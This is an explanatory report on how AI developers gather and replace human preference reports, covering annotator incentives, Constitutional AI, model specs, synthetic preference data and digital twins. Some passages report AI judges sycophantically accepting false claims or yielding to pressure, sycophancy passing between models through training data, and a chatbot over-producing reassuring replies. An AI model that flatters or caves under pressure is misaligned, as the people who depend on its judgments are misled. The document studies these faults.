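|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Hana exaggerates | 20 | 40 | 100 | 53 |
| Owen does the same | 0 | 40 | 100 | 47 |
| Rosa corrects for both | 0 | 20 | 100 | 40 |

In the last row, nobody can do better by changing their answer. The setting is back at 40, but all three reports are false. A developer who used these reports to build Rosa a personal assistant would make it too gentle.

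Using the median, or middle answer, removes the incentive to exaggerate. If everyone is honest, the median is 40, and it stays there if Hana asks for 100. She can change it only by asking for less than 40, which would move the setting further from what she wants. This works for any odd number of people, as long as the choice lies on a single scale and each person has one favourite point. But the median doesn't reflect how much people care. If Hana found anything below 60 unbearable and the others hardly minded, the setting would still be 40.

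Annotators who choose between two replies can't give one a score of 100, but they can still exaggerate, because the Bradley-Terry model treats consistent choices as a sign of strong preference. An annotator who would honestly pick the blunter reply 70% of the time can raise the estimated score gap from 0.85 to 4.6 by picking it 99% of the time.

Ordinary RLHF also resembles an election by Borda count, in which an option scores a point each time a voter ranks it above a rival. Voters can help their favourite by ranking its strongest rival last, even if they like that rival. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes research showing that annotators can have a similar incentive to misreport their preferences.

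### Training methods that resist strategy

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single dishonest annotator can, in the worst case, make the result of an existing training method almost arbitrarily bad. In the paper's example, an annotator who disagrees strongly with everyone else gets their way by pretending to care about a feature that matters to nobody.

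A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k annotators may achieve only 1/k of the best possible average benefit. This follows from a classic voting theorem, which shows that a strategyproof rule must either always follow the same voter's preference or always choose between the same two options, and either can be very bad for most voters.

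Their own method avoids this by assuming that a system can vary each feature of its replies independently. It estimates how much each annotator cares about each feature, then takes the median across annotators. The method is only approximately strategyproof, and the assumption won't always hold, since blunt replies, for instance, tend to be short.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) also assumes that people's preferences are weighted sums of features. It shows that a developer can let people vote separately on each choice the system will face, counting only which option they prefer and not how strongly, so that exaggerating achieves nothing. But two people who slightly prefer an option can then outvote a third for whom it would be disastrous.

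Another option is to choose one person at random and follow their preferences. Each person then does best by reporting honestly, because their report matters only if they are chosen, and then they get what they asked for. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can reproduce the average effect of this lottery, so no one person has to be put in charge.

These proofs show what annotators could gain by lying, but they don't show how often annotators lie. One annotator among thousands has little influence and may never use the product, so has little reason to lie. The temptation is greater for an organised group, or for a small panel whose answers the developer uses to check everything else. It largely disappears when an assistant serves only one person, because that person gets the behaviour they say they prefer.

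### Why it is hard to pay for honesty

Honesty is easiest to reward when answers can later be checked. In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Hao and Duan (2026) designed a scheme that rewards workers with influence instead of money for answering questions such as whether a road is congested. Workers whose answers turn out to be accurate get more weight in later results, and Hao and Duan prove that this makes honesty the best strategy. The platform can check the answers afterwards against data from nearly 40,000 sensors in California's roads, but no sensor data can confirm a personal preference, such as whether Hana really wants 60.

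Peer prediction scores annotators by comparing their answers with each other's. It rewards two annotators for agreeing on the same question and deducts points when their answers to different questions match. Someone who always picks the left-hand reply gains nothing on average, because the rewards and deductions cancel out. But annotators who copy from the same chatbot would agree with each other and score well.

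Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose that the developer also put the questions to a chatbot, then compare annotators only on questions that the chatbot answered the same way. Annotators who copy the chatbot will give the same answer to all of these questions, so their rewards and deductions cancel out. In tests with simulated cheats, the method detected copying and guessing well. It is less reliable against someone who forms an opinion and then mixes it with the chatbot's answer.

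Peer prediction works poorly for preferences. Someone whose tastes are unrelated to other people's will score no better than someone who guesses, and can earn more by reporting what they think others like.

Economists have also designed schemes that charge people for their influence. Hana would pay for any loss that her report caused Owen and Rosa, so she would have no reason to exaggerate. But the developer would have to put a price on those losses and collect money from people who expect to be paid. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payment schemes are often impractical.

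### Proving that a report came from a person

Westwood argues in Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) that the technology to verify human participation exists and only the will to use it is missing. Prolific already checks identity documents. Its chief executive, Bradley, says in an open letter that it also monitors every question in a study for non-human behaviour, and offers customers double their money back for any response that turns out to come from an AI agent.

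Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* that researchers recruit many people for a first study and invite back only those who answered well. This doesn't require identity documents. But if AI agents do better than people on tests of quality, this method could favour the agents.

Proof of personhood is evidence that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account. In principle, it doesn't have to reveal who the person is. An organisation checks each person once and issues a digital credential, which can give every website a different code that can't be traced back to a name. A developer could then ask the same person a question twice to measure how consistent their answers are.

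The organisation still has to make that first check. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, photographs people's irises, and in 2024 Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting such data there. If this data is stolen, people can't change their irises as they would a password. Strict checks also exclude people who have no documents or don't trust the organisation, and these people may already be missing from the data.

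Proof of personhood would make it much harder for one operator to run many fake annotators. But it can't stop a real person from lending their credential or copying answers from a chatbot. To prevent copying, a developer would have to watch people while they work. Xu and Malkin suggest locked-down browsers or, as a last resort, screen recording, which they acknowledge is more invasive. Being watched could also change the answers, especially to personal questions such as whether someone prefers a chatbot's company to their family's.

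## Training on AI feedback and written principles

A developer can collect fewer reports instead of checking that each one comes from a person. With AI feedback, an AI model rates or compares outputs in place of a person, usually following principles people have written. Many developers already get most of their comparisons this way.

### From a list of principles to a trained model

The method goes back to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). Researchers at Anthropic wanted a chatbot that would turn down harmful requests, but they didn't want to pay people to label harmful replies. They started from a model that RLHF had made helpful, and which would therefore help with almost anything. The training had five steps:

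1. People write the principles. The researchers wrote 16, many of them different ways of telling the model to avoid harm.
2. The model criticises and revises its own answers. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model names an app for the job. The researchers tell it to find anything harmful in its answer, and it points out that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy. They then tell it to rewrite the answer, and it advises against hacking. The model revised each answer four times, using a randomly chosen principle each time.
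3. The researchers train a new model on the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.
4. The new model writes two answers to each harmful request, and another model chooses between them using a randomly chosen principle. One principle asks which answer a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.
5. These choices train a reward model, and the rest of the process is the same as in RLHF.

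The researchers combined 182,831 AI comparisons about harm with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, so people still supplied about 43% of the total.

Paid workers judged the resulting chatbot less harmful than one trained on human labels for both harm and helpfulness. But the test favoured the new method, because it held the older chatbot to a standard that its training data didn't reflect. When Anthropic collected the older harm labels, it asked only about harm, which rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". In the new test, it told workers to prefer replies that explained the objection. Changing the standard is easier with written principles, because a developer can edit a sentence and have the AI redo every comparison, whereas human annotators would have to start again.

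### What the leading developers describe in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of separate principles with a long constitution that explains the reasons behind them. Its chatbot, Claude, uses the constitution to write practice conversations and answers and to rank possible answers, all of which can help train later versions. Anthropic treats the constitution as the final authority on how Claude should behave, but didn't say in its announcement how many human comparisons it still uses.

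OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the Spec is mainly for people to read and argue about, and dozens of employees have written parts of it. It sets out which instructions take priority when they conflict, and which default behaviours a user can change. OpenAI leaves the exact training method out of the Spec and uses different techniques for different kinds of behaviour.

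OpenAI also doesn't expect smarter models to make the document unnecessary. It says intelligence can often replace detailed rules in subjects like mathematics, but can't determine how to trade one value against another when people disagree, so people still have to choose. They needn't be annotators, though, because a few dozen employees can write a text that a model then applies millions of times.

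### An open pipeline with almost no annotators

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a complete recipe for a family of models whose data is public, built by the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit. To make preference data for the models that reason before answering, the team collected 200,000 prompts and had two of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, answer each one. The larger model's answer always counted as the preferred one, so neither a person nor an AI judge had to compare the two.

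The researchers trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a model to favour the preferred answers without building a separate reward model. Simply imitating more of the larger Qwen model's answers had made Olmo worse. Contrasting them with much weaker answers made it better at many tasks. A final round of reinforcement learning used automatic checks where possible and an AI judge elsewhere. The scores below are for the version with 7 billion parameters:

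| Test | Before training on pairs | After training on pairs | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| Chat, scored by an AI judge (AlpacaEval 2) | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Safety | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |

The largest version, with 32 billion parameters, scored higher than the Qwen model of the same size on AIME 2025 (78.1 to 70.9) but lower on chat (69.1 to 75.6).

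The method may not work as well for other models. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), training several other models on data from the same two Qwen models changed their average scores by less than one percentage point.

Ettinger and colleagues describe this stage as a way to improve reasoning, although it uses the same kind of data as preference training. There is good reason to expect a larger model to write better proofs, but less reason to expect it to know how blunt an assistant should be or whether a joke is welcome. The pipeline is therefore strong evidence that developers can improve a model's skills without human annotators, but much weaker evidence that they can do without people's preferences.

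### What a few hundred dollars buys

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared human-labelled and AI-labelled data at equal cost. They estimated that a human-labelled pair costs $1.30, while a pair costs about one cent if AI models write the conversation and choose the better reply. At those prices, $400 buys 307 human-labelled pairs or about 39,000 AI ones.

For general helpfulness, models trained on AI data made most of their gains within the first few hundred dollars of spending and then levelled off. Human data beat the best AI result for two of the three base models, but only with a budget of $13,000. For summaries, human data never matched AI data.

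The datasets differed in their summaries as well as their labellers. The human-labelled summaries came from a project published in 2020, while a much newer model wrote the AI-labelled ones. Since the models also learned to imitate the preferred replies, some of the advantage probably came from better writing rather than better labels.

An AI judge also decided which trained models were best. Two of the researchers checked it on 50 comparisons for each task. On helpfulness, they agreed with each other 80% of the time, and the judge agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time. On summaries, they agreed with each other 60% of the time, and the judge agreed with them 78% and 66%. An AI judge may therefore predict a person's choice on everyday requests about as well as another person would, but two researchers and 100 comparisons are too few to establish this for people in general.

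### Where people still come in

Both Constitutional AI and Olmo 3 use more human information than the number of new labels suggests:

| Source | Bai and colleagues | Ettinger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text the model first learned from | Human writing | Web pages, academic papers and other writing |
| Older human labels | The ratings behind the helpful model that revised its own answers | Ratings used to train the Qwen models |
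| Prompts | 42,496 attempts by people to provoke harmful replies, among others | 40,701 from a collection of real chatbot conversations, among others |
| Principles | 16, written by researchers | A rule that the larger model's answer is better |
| Final evaluation | 18,409 comparisons by paid workers | Benchmarks, plus the researchers' own impressions |

The older labels are easy to overlook. Alibaba has described training Qwen 3 partly with a reward model built on human preference data, so Olmo 3 inherits those preferences without its developers collecting them. It may also inherit faults. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a tendency to agree with users can pass from one model to another through neutral preference pairs. A developer who searched such data for flattery might therefore find nothing wrong.

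Projects that use the same model may also inherit the same faults. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the preferred answers for Olmo 3, labelled the AI data for Banerjee and colleagues, and scored answers for *Apertus* (2025), a Swiss project to build an open language model. If that model favours odd answers, all three projects could share the bias, and agreement between the resulting models would be poor evidence that people agree too.

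Developers sometimes prefer a model's writing even when human writing is available. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compared refusals written by people with refusals written by the model itself. The human refusals were so unlike the model's usual writing that training on them made it refuse too often and forget other skills. The developers therefore used the model's own refusals, though people had still decided that it should refuse.

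In the final evaluation, the Olmo researchers supplemented their benchmarks with "vibe tests", in which they asked each candidate model questions and judged the replies themselves. These judgments are preference reports from a few people who know the system well, and the researchers used them to help choose which version to release.

### What a rule leaves out

Suppose Marek tells a chatbot that his father has died and asks for help with a message to his colleagues. One reply opens with a paragraph of condolences, and the other goes straight to a draft. An AI judge applying a principle that favours compassion might choose the condolences every time. But if the developer asked 100 recently bereaved people, perhaps 60 would choose the condolences and 40 the draft.

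Replacing the reports with a rule removes those 40 people from the data. The rule could instead be to choose the reply a grieving person would rate more highly, but the judge would still be guessing at the ratings. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), which condenses people's choices into short lists of principles, describes one version of its judge as relying on what the model has learned about human preferences to fill the gaps.

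A judge that gives probabilities can preserve some of the disagreement. In the original method, Bai and colleagues trained on the judge's probabilities, so a 60% preference could stay at 60%. But when they had the judge reason before choosing, it became almost certain about everything, and they found that training went better if they forced every probability to lie between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, no target gap could then exceed 0.41. That happens to be the right gap for Marek's two replies, but a pair on which everybody agreed would get the same one, so the gap doesn't show how many people would choose each reply.

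More AI comparisons don't solve this problem, because repeated judgments from one model are not equivalent to judgments from different people. Banerjee and colleagues had their labelling model judge each pair 32 times. For helpfulness, about 92% of its votes matched its majority verdict, so the model is very consistent by that measure.

A person's report can also show that a principle is wrong. After too much training, Bai and colleagues' chatbot began telling people "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most hostile prompts. These replies fit the principles well enough to score highly, but the researchers disliked them. They rewrote some of the principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. Scoring many more replies against the original principles would not have fixed the problem.

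### Judges that change their minds

AI judges don't get tired, but some accept false claims about which reply they chose. Wu, who also switched people's choices, tested 15 AI models on 200 pairs of replies. After each model chose a reply and gave its reasons, Wu calmly thanked it for choosing the other one and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six did so between 4.1% and 33.0%.

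People missed 91% of Wu's switches, but the models had an easier task because their own answer and reasoning were still in the conversation. When Wu had them first answer with only a letter, without reasons, four models became significantly more likely to accept the false statements. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, went from accepting 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models detected nearly all the false statements either way.

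Wu also tried open pressure, correctly telling each model which reply it had chosen but saying that the other was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median rate of giving in was 91.4% across 13 models. This excludes two other models, for which a coding error had mixed the two tests.

A judge that is supposed to represent people's preferences has some reason to change its answer when a person states one, but a judge that will adopt almost anyone's opinion can't independently check that opinion. In an ordinary pipeline, the judge answers once and nobody argues with it, so Wu's result is little evidence about the quality of most AI labels. It matters more when the judge reads text that may be written to influence it, such as an AI agent's glowing account of its own work. Wu's models included Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, which are well behind the best current ones, so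 newer judges may give in less easily.

### Asking the public about the principles

If a short text can replace hundreds of thousands of comparisons, it matters a great deal who writes it. Bai and colleagues said they chose their principles in a fairly ad hoc way and thought a wider group should redo them.

In 2023, Anthropic had members of the public help write a constitution for an AI model. According to *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), about 1,000 American adults, recruited to be broadly representative, proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them, which produced a constitution of 75 clauses. Anthropic trained an experimental model on it, but the effect on its products was small. When it released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one principle from the exercise, about respect for disability rights. For the 2026 constitution, Anthropic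 reports getting feedback from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude, and doesn't mention a public vote.

The Apertus developers instead asked people about an existing charter. Respondents ranked the article on knowledge and reasoning as by far the most important of its 11 articles. An AI judge then used the whole charter to score the model's answers on controversial subjects.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise that started from particular cases instead of principles. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. They ranked four possible replies to each prompt and explained their choices, without having to read the Model Spec. An AI model ranked the same replies by applying the Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism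 of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure doesn't measure the effect of the Spec alone. OpenAI acknowledges that its ranking model had earlier been trained on data related to human preferences, so the model might have agreed with people fairly often without seeing the Spec. Running the model without the Spec would show how much the Spec contributed.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, partly with AI and partly through a researcher who read people's explanations. In one conversation, the researcher realised that participants would want the model to respond to an indirect hint of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed. Some proposals clarified wording that people had read differently than OpenAI intended, and others would have changed a principle. OpenAI adopted some for the next version of the Spec, postponed others and rejected the rest.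 It was less willing to change rules that users and developers can't override. It didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

OpenAI had a reasonable argument for not simply following the rankings. Someone who likes one persuasive political message may not have considered what would happen if a chatbot wrote millions of them. But departing from the rankings also meant that the company decided which preferences counted.

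The sample was small for a product with users all over the world. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, leaving an average of about 37 from each of the other 18 countries. Even if those 37 were a random sample and all answered the same question, the margin of error would be about 16 percentage points. Much larger surveys exist, but they ask broader questions. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes a survey of 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries about what they wanted from AI. Many said they wanted more time for life outside work, but that wouldn't help a judge choose between two replies to Marek.

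## Predicting people's answers instead of asking

An AI judge could better guess which reply Marek wants if it had a long record of Marek's answers. A digital twin is an AI model given one person's data and asked to answer as that person would. If twins were accurate enough, people would only have to describe themselves once, and developers could ask the twin every later question.

### How researchers build and score a twin

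Most twins are ordinary language models with a very long prompt. The researcher pastes in what one person has said about themselves and tells the model to answer new questions as that person. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 Americans about their lives and opinions for about two hours each, producing transcripts of about 6,500 words. Other researchers start from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of 2,058 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences.

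Researchers score a twin by holding back some of the person's real answers and comparing them with the twin's. Accuracy measures how close the two sets of answers are. When the options are categories, it is the share of exact matches. On a scale from 1 to 7, an answer that is one point off scores 83%, because the largest possible error is six points. Relative accuracy divides accuracy by people's own test-retest consistency, scored in the same way. Correlation measures, for each question, whether people who gave higher answers have twins that did too.

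Suppose four people rate how much they like a chatbot to make jokes, from 1 to 7:

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Accuracy | Relative accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | | | |
| Same people two weeks later | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 92% | 100% | 0.5 |
| Twins that always answer 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 92% | 100% | 0 |
| Twins that are always two points too high | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 67% | 73% | 1 |

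The twins that always answer 4 look as good as asking people again, but they contain no information about Ana or Dev. The twins whose answers are two points too high rank everyone correctly but would lead a developer to build a chatbot that jokes too much.

Relative accuracy can exceed 100%. If someone's consistency is 68% because they give their usual answer only 80% of the time, a twin that always gave the usual answer would match 80% of their answers, a relative accuracy of 118%.

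### The encouraging results

In the first version of their paper, Park and colleagues reported a relative accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey, an American survey of attitudes. Twins built from Twin-2K-500 did about as well. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that their accuracy was 71.7%, or about 88% of people's own accuracy on a retest.

Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 people from a German household survey not designed for the purpose. The best set-ups reached an accuracy of 78.8% and a correlation of 0.59, which is unusually high. The survey covers subjects such as employment, family and household equipment, where one answer probably often predicts another.

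### New questions for the same people

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran a harder test of Twin-2K-500. They registered their plans for 19 new studies in advance, then invited the people in the dataset back and gave them and their twins the same questions. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job, and 1,784 people took part. Each twin was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with all of one person's earlier answers in the prompt.

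| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| No model, random answers | 62.9% | 0.00 |

The difference in accuracy between the top two rows could easily be due to chance. The extra answers helped rank people, but at a correlation of 0.20, the twins accounted for only about 4% of the differences between people.

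Peng and colleagues also compared the twins' average answers with people's. The typical gap was 0.352 standard deviations, a squared error of about 0.12. A random sample of ten people has an expected squared error of 0.1, so they estimate that the twins' average is about as accurate as asking ten people, though the same arithmetic gives a number closer to eight. Adding more twins wouldn't help much, because they tend to be wrong in the same direction.

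They describe five ways in which the twins distorted people's answers:

1. The twins were too alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to those of a model that knew nothing about the person than to the person's own.
2. They relied on stereotypes. A twin with over 500 answers typically differed from a twin with only demographic facts by 13% of the scale, and from the real person by 25%.
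3. They were more accurate for some people than for others, especially those with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance.
4. They favoured certain views. Their answers showed more trust in other people, more acceptance of hiring algorithms and less concern about targeted advertising.
5. They were too rational and too well informed, often giving the correct answer where people made mistakes.

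The fourth distortion is a particular problem for AI developers, because twins whose answers show too much comfort with technology would probably overstate how much people like what an AI system does.

One pair of results suggests why earlier tests had looked better. People tend to stick with the default option. The twins showed this tendency strongly in a well-known published scenario but not in a new one, probably because the model had been trained on text about the published experiment.

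### The person or the average

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, tested whether twins did badly because people's answers are partly random, which would make them unpredictable by any method. They first predicted each person's answer to a question by taking the average of everyone else's. This beat the language models in all four datasets. On Twin-2K-500, it reached 92.6% of people's retest accuracy, compared with 89.0% for the twins. A method can therefore achieve high relative accuracy without any information about the person.

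Ahn and colleagues then looked only at how far each person's answer was from the average. Participants in Twin-2K-500 had answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart, so the researchers could separate lasting differences from random ones. About 61% of the variation was lasting, and the twins' predictions accounted for about 5%, so noise explains only part of the failure.

Most of the lasting variation was specific to the question. Someone might like jazz more than most people and cilantro less, and a general description of them wouldn't predict either. A person's own earlier answer to the same question captured 58% of this question-specific variation, while the twins captured about 10%. The twins captured roughly a quarter of it on questions about which policies people supported, but less than 1% on the other questions. Political opinions tend to go together, but tastes in a chatbot's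 jokes or tone may be more like tastes in food, which are harder to predict from other facts about a person.

### Why a good assistant can be a poor twin

Developers train chatbots to write what people like to read, which may differ from what people would write themselves. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this difference the Turing-test gap, after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine's replies can pass for a person's.

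Suppose 70% of people asked how to remove a wine stain write one line and 30% write full instructions. If 75% of readers prefer the full instructions, the Bradley-Terry gap is 1.10. Full training multiplies the odds of writing them by exp(1.10/λ), where λ is again the penalty for drifting from earlier behaviour. A chatbot that started out writing exactly as people do would give full instructions 56% of the time if λ is 1, and almost always if λ is 0.1. It would keep writing as people do only if readers liked every answer equally. If the chatbot didn't write like people at first, training could correct this, but only if readers' preferences happened to match the correction needed. Yuan and colleagues found no consistent evidence of this in three datasets.

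They also trained two small models on people's answers from Reddit and Stack Exchange. Giving more weight to answers that readers had voted for made the models worse at predicting other human answers than weighting all answers equally. Favouring unpopular answers, or assigning the same weights at random, did similar damage. The damage therefore came from favouring some answers over others, which moves a model away from the full range of what people write, rather than from people's tastes. Telling a model to adopt a persona restored the average style of human answers better than their variety. Training it directly on human answers, without favouring any, worked best.

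This gap matters less for developers who want preference reports to train reward models, because they need to predict which answer someone would choose, not which they would write. But assistant training also seems to make language models worse at predicting choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested models on records of 208,021 people in behavioural experiments. In almost every comparison, a model predicted people's responses less well after assistant training than before it. The differences were modest, but they grew over successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen models. Adding facts about each participant barely helped.

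The same pattern appears in digital twins. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, used six models to build twins from Twin-2K-500. Accuracy was between 68% and 72%, but most correlations on single questions were below 0.30. In one scenario, about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine because they would rather risk harm by doing nothing than by acting, but twins built on five of the models refused it 0.2% to 9.4% of the time. Most models reproduced 5 to 7 of 16 known quirks of human judgement, but DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11, so this weakness varies by model.

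### Results from late 2026

Park and colleagues have since rerun their study with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, providing the best evidence so far that twins can capture individuals. With both the interview and survey answers in the prompt, the twins matched 72.8% of people's answers on the General Social Survey. People matched 79.5% of their own answers when retested two weeks later, so the twins were 92% as accurate as the people themselves. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 59.3%, and the twins closed about two thirds of the gap between that score and the retest score. The twins also agreed more often with the person (73%) than with a model that knew nothing about them (64%), which reverses the first of Peng and colleagues' distortions.

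Some of this success comes from the choice of questions. Social attitudes are easier to infer from one another than tastes are, and the answers to about one question in ten appeared directly in the interviews. In games where people divided real money, the twins did no better than predicting the average choice for everyone. They also exaggerated the effects of experiments, typically by a factor of about five.

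More data about a person doesn't always help predict their answers. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes evidence that Twin-2K-500 digital twins, even with up to 500 answers to draw on, were easier to predict from a few profile traits than the people they represented, who had more exceptions to their profiles.

Training models on human behaviour may be more promising than giving them longer prompts. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a model, Chiron, on records of people's questionnaire answers, writing and choices. Its average accuracy across 29 kinds of behaviour was 0.504, compared with 0.393 to 0.418 for leading general-purpose models. Park and colleagues also raised their twins' accuracy to 75.2% by training a smaller open model on other participants' answers to the same questions. But such training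 doesn't always carry over to new questions. Ahn and colleagues found that two models fine-tuned on human answers captured less of what was distinctive about a person than they had before fine-tuning.

These results suggest that twins will probably become better than those Peng and colleagues tested. Some of the faults, such as excessive rationality, seem to come from how developers train assistants. Other difficulties would remain even with a much better model.

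### New situations

Even if people are predictable physical systems, a digital twin has only a record of what they have said, and that record may not contain the information needed to predict their answer to a new question. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on the same 500 answers per person, plus up to 650 other people's answers to the question it had to predict. The average correlation between its predictions and people's actual answers stayed below 0.29. The 500 answers may contain little information about those outcomes, though answers to 500 different questions might contain more.

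The problem is worse for experience reports about new products. Ana can try one and say what it was like, but her twin can only extrapolate from her other experiences or from what other people who tried it have said.

### People with unusual preferences

If 90 of 100 users want the same thing, a predictor that always gives the majority's answer will be 90% accurate but wrong about the other ten. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in a Dutch survey. They built digital personas of respondents from answers given before 2023 and tested them on the same people's later answers. The personas did best for people with common patterns of answers and worst for people with rare ones. They also did poorly on subjective questions. Accuracy hardly differed by age or gender, so comparing it only across those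 groups would have missed the problem.

Better information can narrow some of these gaps. When Park and colleagues' twins used only demographic facts, their accuracy differed by 7.9 percentage points between the best and worst predicted political groups. With interviews and surveys, the difference fell to 5.2 points, equal to the difference in how consistently the groups answered when retested. But other people's answers can't reveal a taste that is rare and unrelated to anything else about a person, so a twin can reflect it only if the person has reported it.

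### Changes of mind

A twin built in January has no information about what happened to the person in March. Adding news and dates to the prompt hardly improved predictions when Zhang and Ma tried it with twins of people surveyed during the Covid pandemic. *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026) reports that profiles based on what people did to protect their privacy in 2014 were out of date nine years later, although profiles based on their attitudes lasted better.

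Models also simulate persuasion poorly. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in Britain for their views on subjects such as a universal basic income before and after they read three Reddit comments. Six models then tried to predict each person's final view. Given the person's real starting view, five of the six showed no clear tendency to guess too high or too low, though the typical error was still 0.6 to 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Without it, all six failed, even with facts about the person's background and personality. The models also changed their answers more often than people did, but in smaller steps. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) similarly found that other people's opinions swayed models more easily than they swayed people.

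Twins can also give different answers when nothing has happened to change them. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) compared repeated answers from simulated respondents with those of real people asked again after ten days. The people switched sides 8.1% of the time, while standard personas run on a Qwen model switched 15% to 18% of the time. On one of Google's Gemma models, nearly every kind of persona switched less often than people. A developer using twins to track opinion could therefore mistake random switching for a real change, or fail to detect a change that did occur.

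### Checking the twin

Experts can't reliably tell in advance where twins will go wrong. Peng and colleagues asked 68 people, mostly academics and managers, to predict the results of five experiments for both people and twins. The real effect on people fell within the experts' margin of error every time, but the effect on twins fell outside it in three of the five. The researchers found the twins' weaknesses only because they could ask the same people new questions.

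A twin could answer the questions it is confident about and leave the rest to the person. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (Chan, Di and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 88 paid survey workers and GPT-4o. The twins were confident enough to answer about half of the questions, and on those they were off by an average of 0.97 points on a seven-point scale. On the rest, their guesses would have been off by about 1.5 points. Confidence was therefore a useful guide to accuracy, but the researchers could establish this only by having workers answer every question themselves.

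Whenever the developer replaced the underlying model, a twin would need checking against new answers from people, even if it had passed every earlier test. When Park and colleagues gave the same interviews and surveys to GPT-4o instead of Claude Opus 5.5, the extra information did less to correct the twins' average answers.

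## Running a pipeline on fewer human reports

An AI model can't check its own predictions of what people want, so a developer with few human answers has to choose which questions to ask people, which cases to leave to AI, and whose answers to collect.

### Asking what is hardest to predict

A developer learns little from a comparison if the result is already obvious. Suppose the current Bradley-Terry scores give reply A a probability p of beating reply B. A common measure of how informative the answer will be is p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even match, 0.09 if A has a 90% chance, and 0.01 if it has a 99% chance.

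In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) used this measure in a method based on Swiss chess tournaments, where players meet opponents with similar records. They gave 100 items hidden scores and simulated people's choices between them. Their method needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average to rank the items. The usual approach, which fits a Bradley-Terry model to randomly chosen pairs, needed more than 17,500 to do better.

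That sevenfold saving probably overstates what a developer would gain. In the simulation, every item had a true score, so even close comparisons had a right answer, though the responses were noisy. Real people may have no opinion on a close comparison, and the method would keep returning to it because their answers stay unpredictable. The method also ranks a fixed list, whereas a reward model has to score replies that nobody has compared.

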